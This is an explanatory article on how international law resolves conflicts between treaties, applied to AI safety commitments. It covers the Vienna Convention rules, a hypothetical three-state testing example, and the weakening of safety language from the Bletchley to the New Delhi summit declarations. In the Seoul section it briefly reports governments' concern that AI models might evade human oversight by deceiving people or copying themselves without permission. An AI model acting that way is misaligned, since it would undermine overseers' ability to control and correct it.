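# Conflicts between international AI safety commitments, and which ones prevail

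## The rules international law uses when two treaties conflict

International AI safety commitments are promises by states, international organisations and companies to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. They include treaties, European Union law, clauses in trade agreements, summit declarations, understandings between two governments and company pledges. These promises were made for different purposes, and many of them cover the same AI models. If one agreement obliges a government to inspect a model before its release and another promises foreign companies market access without such inspections, somebody has to work out which promise prevails.

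International law has rules for conflicts between treaties. A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that is binding under international law, whatever its title. Summit declarations and company pledges are normally non-binding, meaning they create no obligation enforceable under international law. A non-binding commitment cannot override a treaty, though it may influence how people interpret one.

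National law settles most conflicts between rules by rank. A constitution overrides a statute, which overrides a ministry's regulation. States have no common legislature, and there is very little ranking among their agreements. According to the legal commentary *Article 30*, the lack of a central legislator makes contradictions between treaties both likely and difficult to resolve.

Most of the rules states have for conflicting treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about treaties. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted it. It entered into force in 1980, and United Nations records list 119 parties. The United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, has never ratified it but accepts parts of it as a restatement of customary law, according to an encyclopedia entry on the Convention. Customary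 law is unwritten law that develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, and it generally binds states whether or not they have signed anything. Many of the Convention's rules are customary, according to its entry in the treaty database LegaCarta.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, confirmed that the articles on interpretation, Articles 31 to 33, reflect customary international law. That passage does not cover the articles on successive treaties and side agreements. A government that wanted to rely on those articles against the United States would have to show separately that they also reflect customary law.

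### What makes a text a treaty

Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. It can consist of one document or several, and its name makes no difference. An exchange of letters, a joint communiqué or the minutes of a meeting can be a treaty.

The ICJ (1994) considered whether signed minutes were legally binding in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain over islands, shoals and a sea boundary. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed the minutes in December 1990, during a Gulf summit in Doha. Under the minutes, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia would continue mediating until May 1991, after which the parties could take the matter to the Court. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister stated that he had never thought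 he was committing Bahrain to anything legally binding, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have allowed him to.

The Court looked at the terms of the text and the circumstances in which the ministers drew it up. The minutes reaffirmed earlier obligations, gave the king a task with a deadline, and set out when the dispute could go to court. An earlier committee of the same three countries had also kept minutes, but those only recorded discussions. The 1990 minutes listed commitments that the governments had accepted, so the Court considered them a treaty. It found no need to consider what either minister had privately intended.

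Qatar had waited about six months before applying to register the minutes with the UN, and it had not filed them with the Arab League. The Court also found that neither fact made the minutes any less binding. A state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before UN organs, but the treaty still binds the parties.

Lawyers often describe the test as whether the parties intended to be bound. After this judgment, that intention has to be inferred from the text and its setting. Officials who want an AI communiqué to have no legal force should therefore write "intend to" where a treaty would have "shall", and preferably add a sentence denying legal effect. Calling the document a "declaration" would give them little protection if the body listed agreed duties and dates. An agreement can also be binding without being written, since Article 3 of the Convention does not affect the legal force of unwritten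 agreements.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Signing a treaty can fix its text as final and normally signals that the government intends to take further steps toward joining, but states more often consent to be bound through ratification. A state ratifies a treaty by formally notifying its treaty partners, or the depositary that keeps the treaty's documents, that it accepts the treaty. National law often requires a parliament's approval first. Signature alone is enough if the treaty gives it that effect, or if the negotiating states otherwise agreed that it should (Article 12).

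Ratifying a treaty may not immediately change a state's main duties, because the treaty must also enter into force. Its text normally says when this happens, for example after five ratifications. If it doesn't, the treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound (Article 24). Each party must then perform it in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use its own national law to justify failing to do so (Article 27). An AI treaty that twenty governments have signed but none has ratified therefore does not displace any agreement already in force between them, such as an older trade agreement.

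Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its central aims. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, unless the wait becomes unduly long.

The duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose is much weaker than a duty to comply with the treaty. Suppose a government has signed, but not ratified, a treaty on testing AI models before release. Allowing one untested model onto the market would probably not defeat the treaty's purpose, because testing could still begin when the treaty takes effect. But a binding promise to exempt its largest developer from testing for ten years might well defeat it. The government can also end this duty by announcing that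 it will not ratify.

### What counts as a conflict

Suppose one treaty forbids the release of untested frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and another treaty between the same states permits it. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules conflict.

Under the narrow definition, the two rules on untested models do not conflict. This definition goes back to Wilfred Jenks, who argued in his 1953 article "The Conflict of Law-Making Treaties" that two rules conflict only when a state cannot follow both at the same time. Here a state can follow both by testing everything and leaving its permission unused. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, concludes that rights and exemptions can never trigger a conflict under this definition, because a state can forgo them without breaking the law.

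Under the wide definition, a permission can conflict with an obligation. Vranes (2006) argues for this view in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory* and proposes to detect conflicts with a "test of violation" introduced by the legal theorist Hans Kelsen. Roughly, two rules conflict if a state that acts on one would violate the other. If one rule permits the release of an untested model and another prohibits it, a state that uses the permission breaks the prohibition, so the two rules conflict. Joost Pauwelyn's 2003 book on how the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO) relates to other international law is part of the same debate. *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* cites the book for its analysis of the three main types of conflict, and cites Vranes for the theory behind them.

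The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) also defines conflict broadly. Two rules conflict if both are valid, both apply to the situation, and they lead to incompatible decisions, so that somebody must choose between them. Lawyers constantly cite the document's forty-two conclusions on clashes between branches of international law, but the conclusions are not themselves law. A United Nations summary of the Commission's work records that it only "took note" of them. They have to be read together with the much longer study by Koskenniemi, who chaired the Commission's study group, in *Fragmentation of international law*.

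If the definition of conflict excludes clashes between a permission and a prohibition, the prohibition prevails automatically, because the rules for resolving conflicts never apply. Vranes objects that this prevents anyone from asking whether the states meant the permission to prevail, perhaps because it was the later or more specific rule.

That result preserves the ban on untested models, but the narrow definition can also defeat a safety rule. If a trade treaty forbids its parties to restrict imports of foreign software, and a safety treaty permits them to keep out untested models, the narrow definition gives priority to the trade rule, again without argument. It favours whichever rule the drafters happened to write as an obligation, which seems a poor way to find out what the states agreed. The wide definition at least raises the question of which rule should prevail.

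Neither definition fully describes what lawyers do in practice. The Lieber Institute's *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* uses the law of war as an example. One body of law prohibits states from resorting to force, and another commands them to use force in certain ways once fighting has begun. Logically the two clash, yet few lawyers see a conflict, because they have learned from experience to apply both together. Whether officials see a conflict between a testing rule and a trade rule may likewise depend on more than the two texts.

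### Reading treaties as compatible

Before concluding that two treaties conflict, a lawyer will try to read them as compatible. The International Law Commission calls this the principle of harmonization. When several rules bear on one issue, the interpreter should read them, as far as possible, as a single set of compatible obligations. The ICJ repeated the principle in its climate opinion and described it as generally recognised.

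Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Under paragraph 3(c), they must also consider other relevant rules of international law that bind the parties in their dealings with one another. The ICJ relied on this provision in 2003, in a case between Iran and the United States about attacks on oil platforms. It refused to read their 1955 treaty as operating independently of the rest of international law.

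Other treaties can count among those relevant rules. The Commission considers them most relevant where the parties to the treaty being interpreted have also joined the other treaty, where the other treaty's rule has become customary law, or where it shows what the parties commonly understood a term to mean. A company's safety pledge is not a rule of international law, so it does not qualify under paragraph 3(c).

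The meaning of a treaty term can also change over time. In 1997 the ICJ held that a treaty between Hungary and Slovakia on dams on the Danube could incorporate new environmental standards, because its clauses required the parties to protect water quality and nature. A treaty that required "adequate" tests of AI models would probably work similarly. Tests that satisfied it one year could fall short a few years later, once evaluators had found better ones, without any amendment to the text.

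Harmonization would succeed, for example, if a trade agreement forbade "unnecessary" delays to digital products and a safety treaty required thirty days of testing. An interpreter could read the delay required by the safety treaty as necessary, so the parties could comply with both treaties. If the trade agreement instead barred parties from requiring any test before release, an interpreter could not honestly reconcile the two, and the parties would need rules of priority.

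### Earlier and later treaties

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention contains the main rules of priority. The first thing to look for is a conflict clause, a provision on how a treaty relates to other treaties. If a treaty specifies that it is subject to another one, the other one prevails (Article 30(2)). A special type of conflict clause, the disconnection clause, lets some parties, usually EU members, apply their own common rules to one another. The Commission advises drafters to make conflict clauses as clear and specific as possible, and warns that such clauses may not affect the rights of third parties.

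Without a conflict clause, lawyers turn to Article 30, which covers only treaties relating to "the same subject matter", a phrase the Convention does not define. If lawyers classify treaties by their labels, a trade agreement and an AI safety treaty have different subjects even when they regulate the same model, and Article 30 would not help with many important conflicts. They could instead look at the treaties' effects and treat the two as sharing a subject wherever carrying out one interferes with carrying out the other.

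According to the International Law Commission, the later date carries most weight when two treaties belong to the same regime, meaning that common institutions link them or they pursue similar aims. If the treaties belong to different regimes, such as a trade treaty and a safety treaty, the later one does not necessarily have presumptive priority, and the Commission says states should try to accommodate both.

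The outcome then depends on who the parties are. If all the parties to the earlier treaty have also joined the later one, Article 59 ends the earlier treaty if the parties intended the later one to govern the matter, or if the two are so incompatible that they cannot be applied at the same time. Otherwise, the later-in-time rule of Article 30(3) applies, and the earlier treaty continues only as far as it is compatible with the later one. For example, if an old AI treaty required testing and accident reporting, and a new treaty among the same states abolished the testing requirement, the duty to report accidents would remain.

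More often, the two treaties' memberships only partly overlap. Article 30(4) then determines which treaty applies between each pair of states. Two states that belong to both treaties follow the later-in-time rule between themselves. If one state belongs to both and the other to only one, the treaty they share governs their relations, even if the other treaty is later.

That follows from the more basic rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (one that is not a party to it) without that state's consent (Article 34). Consent to an obligation must be express and in writing (Article 35), while consent to a right is presumed unless the state indicates otherwise (Article 36). A treaty rule can also bind third states by becoming customary law (Article 38), but that requires much wider support than a handful of parties can give.

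Some members of a multilateral treaty may agree to change it just between themselves, which is called an *inter se* agreement, or side agreement. Article 41 allows this if the treaty provides for such changes. If the treaty neither provides for them nor prohibits them, the side agreement must meet two conditions. It must not affect the other parties' rights or the performance of their obligations, and it must not depart from a provision that is essential to the object and purpose of the treaty as a whole. The states involved must also notify the other parties of the planned agreement. According to the Commission, states often use side agreements to go further than the original treaty, for example by adopting stricter measures than the other parties would accept. An agreement to do less than the treaty requires is much less likely to meet either condition.

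Even under these rules, a state that has made incompatible promises to different partners stays bound by both treaties. Article 30(5) expressly preserves its responsibility for entering into, or carrying out, a treaty that is incompatible with its obligations to another state. In practice the state has to choose which treaty to perform. It is then responsible to the other partner, and must stop the breach and make good the injury.

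The Commission concedes that no general rule determines which treaty the state should choose. Valentin Jeutner's 2017 book *Irresolvable Norm Conflicts in International Law* calls a conflict with no legal solution a legal dilemma. According to an account on Völkerrechtsblog, the older view was that a legal system resolves every conflict the moment it arises. That view offers little practical help to a government facing two angry treaty partners.

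Courts have given little guidance on conflicts between successive treaties. The Commission found few cases and discussed one, *Slivenko v. Latvia*. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let Latvia rely on an earlier treaty with Russia to limit its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights. The later treaty prevailed, but it was also the treaty that the court exists to enforce. A tribunal whose powers came from the agreement with Russia might have started from that agreement instead. So the outcome of a conflict between an AI treaty and a trade treaty could depend heavily on which of them has a court or an arbitration panel.

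A state injured by a treaty partner's breach may also be able to suspend or terminate the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The breach must be material, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured state can act alone. If it has more, the other parties can suspend or terminate it together, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the offender. Any party other than the offender can also suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes every party's position. A treaty to restrain the development of frontier AI could well be of that kind, since one party's defection would put all the others at a disadvantage.

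### Special and general rules

Under the special-law rule, *lex specialis*, a more specific rule takes precedence over a more general one or guides the general rule's interpretation. The Vienna Convention has no article on this, but the International Law Commission treats it as a generally accepted technique. The Commission reasons that a specific rule tends to suit the circumstances better and often reflects more closely what the states wanted. A clause on AI in medical devices would normally take precedence over a clause on AI in general.

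Very often the general rule still applies alongside the special one. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ held that the human right to life continues to apply in wartime. Whether a particular killing is "arbitrary", and so violates that right, depends on the more specific law of armed conflict. The general rule also fills any gap the special one leaves, and it applies in full again if the special arrangement breaks down.

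The Commission lists reasons a general rule may prevail over a special one. For example, the special rule might frustrate the general rule's purpose, harm third parties whom the general rule protects, or upset a balance of rights and duties. There is no fixed order of priority between the special-law rule and the later-in-time rule. If an older treaty deals with AI testing in detail and a newer one contains a sweeping clause on free digital trade, the special-law rule favors the older treaty and the later-in-time rule favors the newer one. The Commission says context must decide, which gives government advisers little guidance.

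The climate proceedings at the ICJ raised the question of how far a special treaty can displace other rules. Some states argued that the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement were a carefully balanced compromise and displaced all other rules on the subject. On that view, a state that complied with the climate treaties would have had no further duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the environment.

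The Court rejected the argument in its climate opinion. Following the Commission's earlier work on state responsibility, it said that one provision displaces another on the same subject only if the two are actually inconsistent or the parties have shown that they intended one to exclude the other. The Court found no inconsistency between the climate treaties and the other relevant rules, and no intention to exclude those rules. The preambles of the climate convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules, and the treaties' object and purpose did not suggest a wish to replace them. In the Court's view, the diplomats' careful negotiation of every line did not show such an intention, because they knew about the other rules and could have excluded them in writing.

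Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, expects the opinion to make it much harder to claim that one set of treaties determines all of a state's obligations on a subject. Just Security, a law and policy publication, lists the Court's rejection of the special-law argument among the opinion's main findings on states' obligations. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but governments and tribunals give the Court's reasoning considerable weight.

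The same reasoning should apply to AI. A government could not claim that its new AI treaty is the only law on AI and frees it from human rights or trade obligations, unless it could show a real inconsistency or treaty wording that excludes those obligations. A trade ministry that wanted its agreement to exclude safety rules would have to show the same. The Court rejected the argument that the climate treaties displace other law in general, but an individual specific clause can still prevail over an individual general one if the two are really inconsistent.

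### Rules that outrank ordinary treaties

A few rules of international law, called peremptory norms or *jus cogens*, rank above the rest, and the international community of states as a whole accepts that no agreement may set them aside. The usual examples, according to the International Law Commission, are the prohibitions of aggression, slavery, genocide, racial discrimination, apartheid and torture, the basic rules of humanitarian law in armed conflict, and the right to self-determination. A treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it (Article 53 of the Vienna Convention). If a new peremptory norm emerges, existing treaties that conflict with it come to an end (Article 64).

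The list of peremptory norms includes no rule about AI safety. An agreement to supply AI systems for a genocide would be void, but peremptory norms would not invalidate even a reckless agreement between two governments to stop testing AI models.

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention is expressly subject to this rule. According to the International Law Commission, binding Security Council decisions have the same priority. A conflicting treaty provision is inapplicable only to the extent of the conflict, whereas a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. If the Council ordered every state to stop exporting a certain kind of AI system, states would have to stop deliveries they had promised under trade agreements, but the rest of each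 agreement would remain in force.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such an order. No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions do not normally bind UN members, so Article 103 gives them no priority over a treaty.

Lawyers sometimes add obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole. Every state may complain about a breach of one. Not all of them override treaties, since only some are also peremptory norms.

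### An example with three states

In 2027, states A, B and C conclude a treaty under which each must test frontier models before their release on its territory. In 2029, A and C waive testing for each other in a second treaty, under which each may release its own models untested and must admit the other's untested models. Both treaties are in force, neither has a conflict clause, and the testing treaty has no provision on side agreements. The table gives the duties between each pair of states on these facts and on two variations.

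| Pair of states | B stays outside the waiver | B joins the waiver | C never joined the testing treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Must test | Need not test | Must test |
| B and C | Must test | Need not test | No duties under either treaty |
| A and C | Need not test, if Article 41 allows the waiver | Need not test | Must honour the waiver |

On the original facts, Article 30(4)(b) makes the testing treaty govern what A and C owe B, because it is the only treaty B shares with them. The waiver cannot reduce B's rights, because B never consented to it. If A releases an untested model, it breaches its duty to B, and C's agreement is no defence.

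The later treaty would normally prevail between A and C, so neither could object to the other's untested models. But their waiver is a side agreement that probably fails both conditions in Article 41. B had a right to have models tested in A and C, partly because software released in one country soon spreads to others. Testing is also the main purpose of the 2027 treaty. If the treaty had required tests only before a model's export to another party, the waiver would be more likely to meet the conditions, since A could skip tests on exports to C and still carry out every test it owed to B.

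If Article 41 forbids the waiver, it is arguable whether the waiver still binds A and C, because the article does not declare forbidden side agreements void. The waiver may still prevent A and C from holding each other to the tests, while both are answerable to B.

B still has to test its own models, while A and C do not. It can demand that they resume testing and claim reparation. It can also treat the waiver, once A and C act on it, as a material breach. To suspend the 2027 treaty on its own, B would have to show either that the breach specially affects it or that the breach radically changes the position of every party. B has a fair case on the first ground, because only its developers would be paying for testing.

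Under the narrow definition of conflict, the duty to test would, oddly, still apply between A and C even though they had just agreed to drop it. Each could obey both treaties by testing its own models anyway, so Jenks would find no conflict in that part of the waiver. Under the wide definition, the permission not to test does conflict with the duty to test, and the later-in-time rule can give effect to what A and C agreed.

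If B joins the 2029 treaty as a full party, all the parties to the earlier treaty are also parties to the later one. The earlier treaty's testing duties then lapse for all three states under Article 30(3), or the whole earlier treaty ends under Article 59 if that is what they intended. From that day on, no state has a legal complaint about untested models. B keeps its claims for tests that A and C skipped before it joined, unless it gives them up. If B has signed the 2029 treaty but not ratified it, its rights under the testing treaty remain in force.

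If C never joined the testing treaty, that treaty binds only A and B, and C, as a third state, may release untested models at home without wronging B. Article 41 is irrelevant, because A and C are not changing a treaty to which both belong. But A has promised B that it will test models before their release on A's territory, and has promised C that it will admit C's models without a test. When a C company brings a new model to market in A, A cannot keep both promises, which is a conflict even on Jenks's narrow definition. The treaties' dates do not settle which promise prevails, because B is not a party to the 2029 treaty and C is not a party to the 2027 treaty. A can ask B to exempt C's models or ask C to accept tests. If both refuse, A will breach one of the treaties whatever it does, and will owe reparation to the other party to that treaty.

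## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on AI: at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in New Delhi (February 2026). They issued at least one joint text each time. Of the 28 countries represented at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text, but that text treats dangerous AI very differently from the Bletchley declaration.

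### Who endorsed each text

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the first declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined almost a year later. On the summit's second day, leaders of ten of the countries and the EU met ten AI companies to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, does not list China among the participants.

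In Seoul, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They annexed a statement of intent on safety science, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) published. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland attended the Bletchley summit but are not among the 27.

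The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries signed it, along with the EU and the African Union. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the total number of Paris signatories at 61, including China.

The two countries that had earlier refused to sign both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89 endorsers, made up of 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The countries include Russia, Iran, the United States and China. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) puts the total at 91. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only Bletchley countries missing from the declaration's own list.

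### What the governments promised

At Bletchley, the governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about losing control of systems that do not do what people want.

The ministers in Seoul no longer used the word "catastrophic", but they were much more specific. They described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to identify risk thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them, and had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* overstated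 the commitment when it reported a decision to set "red lines", since the ministers had only planned to work on proposals.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the proposals. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gives the text as it stood three days before the summit. In it, the governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic texts, "note" means to acknowledge that something exists without endorsing it. The governments want AI to be safe, but the only specific danger they promise to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity".

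The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "harm". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognise the importance of security, of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks "that enable innovation".

The Bletchley governments said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and put testing tools and public-sector expertise on their own agenda. In Seoul, ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to write testing guidelines together through their AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. The leaders in Seoul supported creating and expanding these institutes and wanted them to form an international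 network. The Paris and New Delhi texts mention neither the institutes nor model testing.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI that governments want | Safe, human-centric, trustworthy, responsible | Safe, secure, trustworthy | Safe, secure, trustworthy, among other qualities | Secure, trustworthy, robust |
| Severe risks | Catastrophic harm; misuse and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of oversight | Dropped | Dropped |
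| Risk thresholds | None | Proposals planned before Paris | Dropped | Dropped |
| Testing | Developers should test; governments build tools and expertise | Governments promote outside evaluations and plan joint guidelines | Dropped | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Safety institutes | None, but support for a research network | Support for institutes and a network between them | Dropped | Dropped |
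| Developers' responsibility | "Particularly strong" | "Particular" | Earlier voluntary commitments noted | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Earlier summits | Not applicable | Built upon | Commended | Not mentioned |

### Why no declaration overrides another

None of these texts appears to be a treaty. The governments "resolve", "affirm", "plan" and "encourage", but never use the word "shall", and the texts have no articles on ratification, entry into force or disputes. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) asked member states' ambassadors to approve what it called a non-binding instrument. This is only one participant's view, but because the EU recorded it before the Paris summit, it can't be an excuse made up later to avoid a duty.

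The Seoul plan on thresholds comes closest to the Doha minutes that the International Court of Justice treated as binding, because it sets a task and a date. But "plan" and "ambition" are words a lawyer would choose to avoid creating a duty. The Institut de Droit International (1983), an association of international lawyers, took the view in a resolution that such declarations of intent have no legal force if their authors do not wish to be bound, unless they have given rise to estoppel, a bar on going back on one's word.

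Article 30 of the Vienna Convention ranks only treaties, so its later-in-time rule does not apply to the declarations. Governments remained free to agree to something weaker after the Bletchley Declaration, which the New Delhi text did not repeal.

Even if all four texts had been treaties, Article 30(3) would have left the older safety provisions in force. The New Delhi text omits those provisions, but it permits nothing that the Bletchley governments ruled out.

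### The International Law Commission's draft conclusions

States increasingly choose non-binding texts over treaties. Zimmermann (2021) says they do so because such texts are flexible, take effect quickly, and normally don't require parliaments to be involved. Governments can also keep these texts confidential, because the UN Charter's registration requirement does not cover them.

The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2023 and chose one of its members, Mathias Forteau of France, to draft proposals. A UN funding crisis shortened the Commission's 2025 session and delayed debate on his proposals by a year. In 2026 the Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. Santalova (2026) gives their wording in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*.

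Draft conclusion 3 defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effects under international law. Under draft conclusion 4, the participants' intention determines whether an agreement is non-binding. If they have not stated their intention, a lawyer has to infer it case by case from various elements taken as a whole.

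Under draft conclusion 5, an express statement in an agreement that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to identify the participants' intention. Forteau had proposed "sufficient". The committee that revised his draft added "normally" because other clauses, such as a procedure for settling disputes, might contradict the disclaimer, according to its chair, Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. Some members also insisted that the lack of a disclaimer does not make a text binding.

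No summit declaration contains a disclaimer covering the whole text. The New Delhi declaration uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, but only to describe particular measures, projects or guidelines. Draft conclusion 4 therefore applies. The declarations' verbs, their lack of treaty clauses and the EU's handling of the Paris text all suggest that the governments did not intend to be bound.

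A largely non-binding text can contain a binding clause. During the debate, a Commission member cited two regional codes of conduct on maritime crime that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each. Forteau had argued in his latest report that such a provision automatically turns the agreement into a treaty, but Santalova reports that he will address these exceptional cases in his commentary. If governments at a future AI summit wrote one firm duty into a declaration, such as a duty to report serious accidents, it might bind them despite the softer language around it.

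The draft conclusions are unfinished and are not law. Forteau is due to propose a list of the relevant elements next year, along with conclusions on the legal implications of non-binding agreements. The International Law Commission (2026) adopted its annual report on 30 July. States began discussing it in the General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October (UN Sixth Committee, *Report of the International Law Commission*, 2026).

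### How a non-binding declaration can still matter

A declaration can affect how lawyers read a treaty. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application (paragraph (a)), and any later practice that establishes their agreement about its interpretation (paragraph (b)). Fife reports that some Commission members held that an agreement need not be binding to count as later practice.

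At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries described how AI might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and right afterwards affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the treaties that ban those weapons. A lawyer could cite this as evidence that governments think the treaties cover help from an AI model. But those countries are only a fraction of the treaties' parties, and Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the agreement of all of them, so the statement would be supplementary evidence at best.

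A declaration by every party to a treaty would carry more weight, and it could strengthen or weaken the treaty. Suppose an AI treaty required "adequate" testing. If all its parties later declared that outside experts should evaluate the most capable models, that would support a strict reading of "adequate". If they instead praised "industry-led voluntary measures", as governments did in New Delhi, a government could argue that a company's own tests were enough. Under that reading, the duty to test would remain but require less. Declarations made before a treaty do not fall under Article 31(3), so the existing summit texts could serve only as background to a future AI treaty.

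Good faith and estoppel offer a weaker route. Estoppel helps only a state that has relied on another's word to its own detriment. A country might have an argument, for example, if it closed its own testing programme because another had promised to share evaluation data. But the Seoul ministers planned to share such data only "as appropriate", which leaves little to rely on. Santalova notes that Commission members were also cautious about applying either doctrine to non-binding texts. They more readily accepted that such texts can contribute to customary law or prepare the way for a treaty.

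Politically, each declaration is a starting point for the next. Leaders in Seoul built on Bletchley, and governments in Paris at least commended both earlier summits, but the New Delhi declaration did neither. Its security section is identical to the one in the draft that the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) eight days before the summit opened. Because the declaration has no language on thresholds, diplomats who use it as their model for the next summit will have to propose that language again.

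### Dilution or a division of labour

The table supports a simple account in which governments set a safety baseline at Bletchley, made it more precise in Seoul and then abandoned it. The thresholds are the clearest case, since ministers had set themselves a deadline, but the Paris statement contains no proposals, new date or explanation.

A more favourable account is that governments widened the summits to include more countries and subjects, and left safety to specialists. The Paris organisers planned a broader meeting from the start, with topics that included work, culture and AI in the public interest. India, as The Week put it, "widened the lens" to include economic development. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the Paris text as building on Bletchley and Seoul. For a country with little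 computing power, the New Delhi language on affordable access may well be more useful than a threshold for models that are not being built there.

But a wider agenda does not explain why safety was dropped, because the Seoul ministers covered innovation, education and developing countries in the same document as weapons and thresholds. Wider membership does not fully explain it either. China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and the Paris text already omitted severe risks, though it had far fewer endorsers than the New Delhi text would.

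The specialists took up part of the work. The smaller group of governments that discussed testing at Bletchley announced in Seoul a "shared ambition" to build a network, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement*, the heads of the institutes committed to working towards a common technical approach to "AI safety research, testing, and guidance".

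In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government, which became the network's coordinator, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* also describes a new mandate for the network.

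The renamed network has kept working on tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that the network has published agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which use software to measure what a model can do. Its members later met in Seoul and produced a best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. This is close to the joint testing guidelines that ministers planned in 2024, so there is a real division of labour on testing methods.

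That account is much harder to defend on thresholds. Scientists can measure how much a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, but governments have to decide how much help is too much and what to do when a model exceeds that limit. The ministers had accepted a role in that decision. Governments in Paris and New Delhi did not hand the decision to the network, which neither text mentions. The network would also be poorly suited to making a worldwide decision, because China, India and Russia are not members. The dilution account therefore fits the commitments on severe risks and thresholds better, while testing has survived among a small group of governments.

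### The Geneva summit in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. A Swiss minister announced the dates in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He said Switzerland wanted all countries, including developing ones, to take part in AI, and wanted AI governance to work in practice. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

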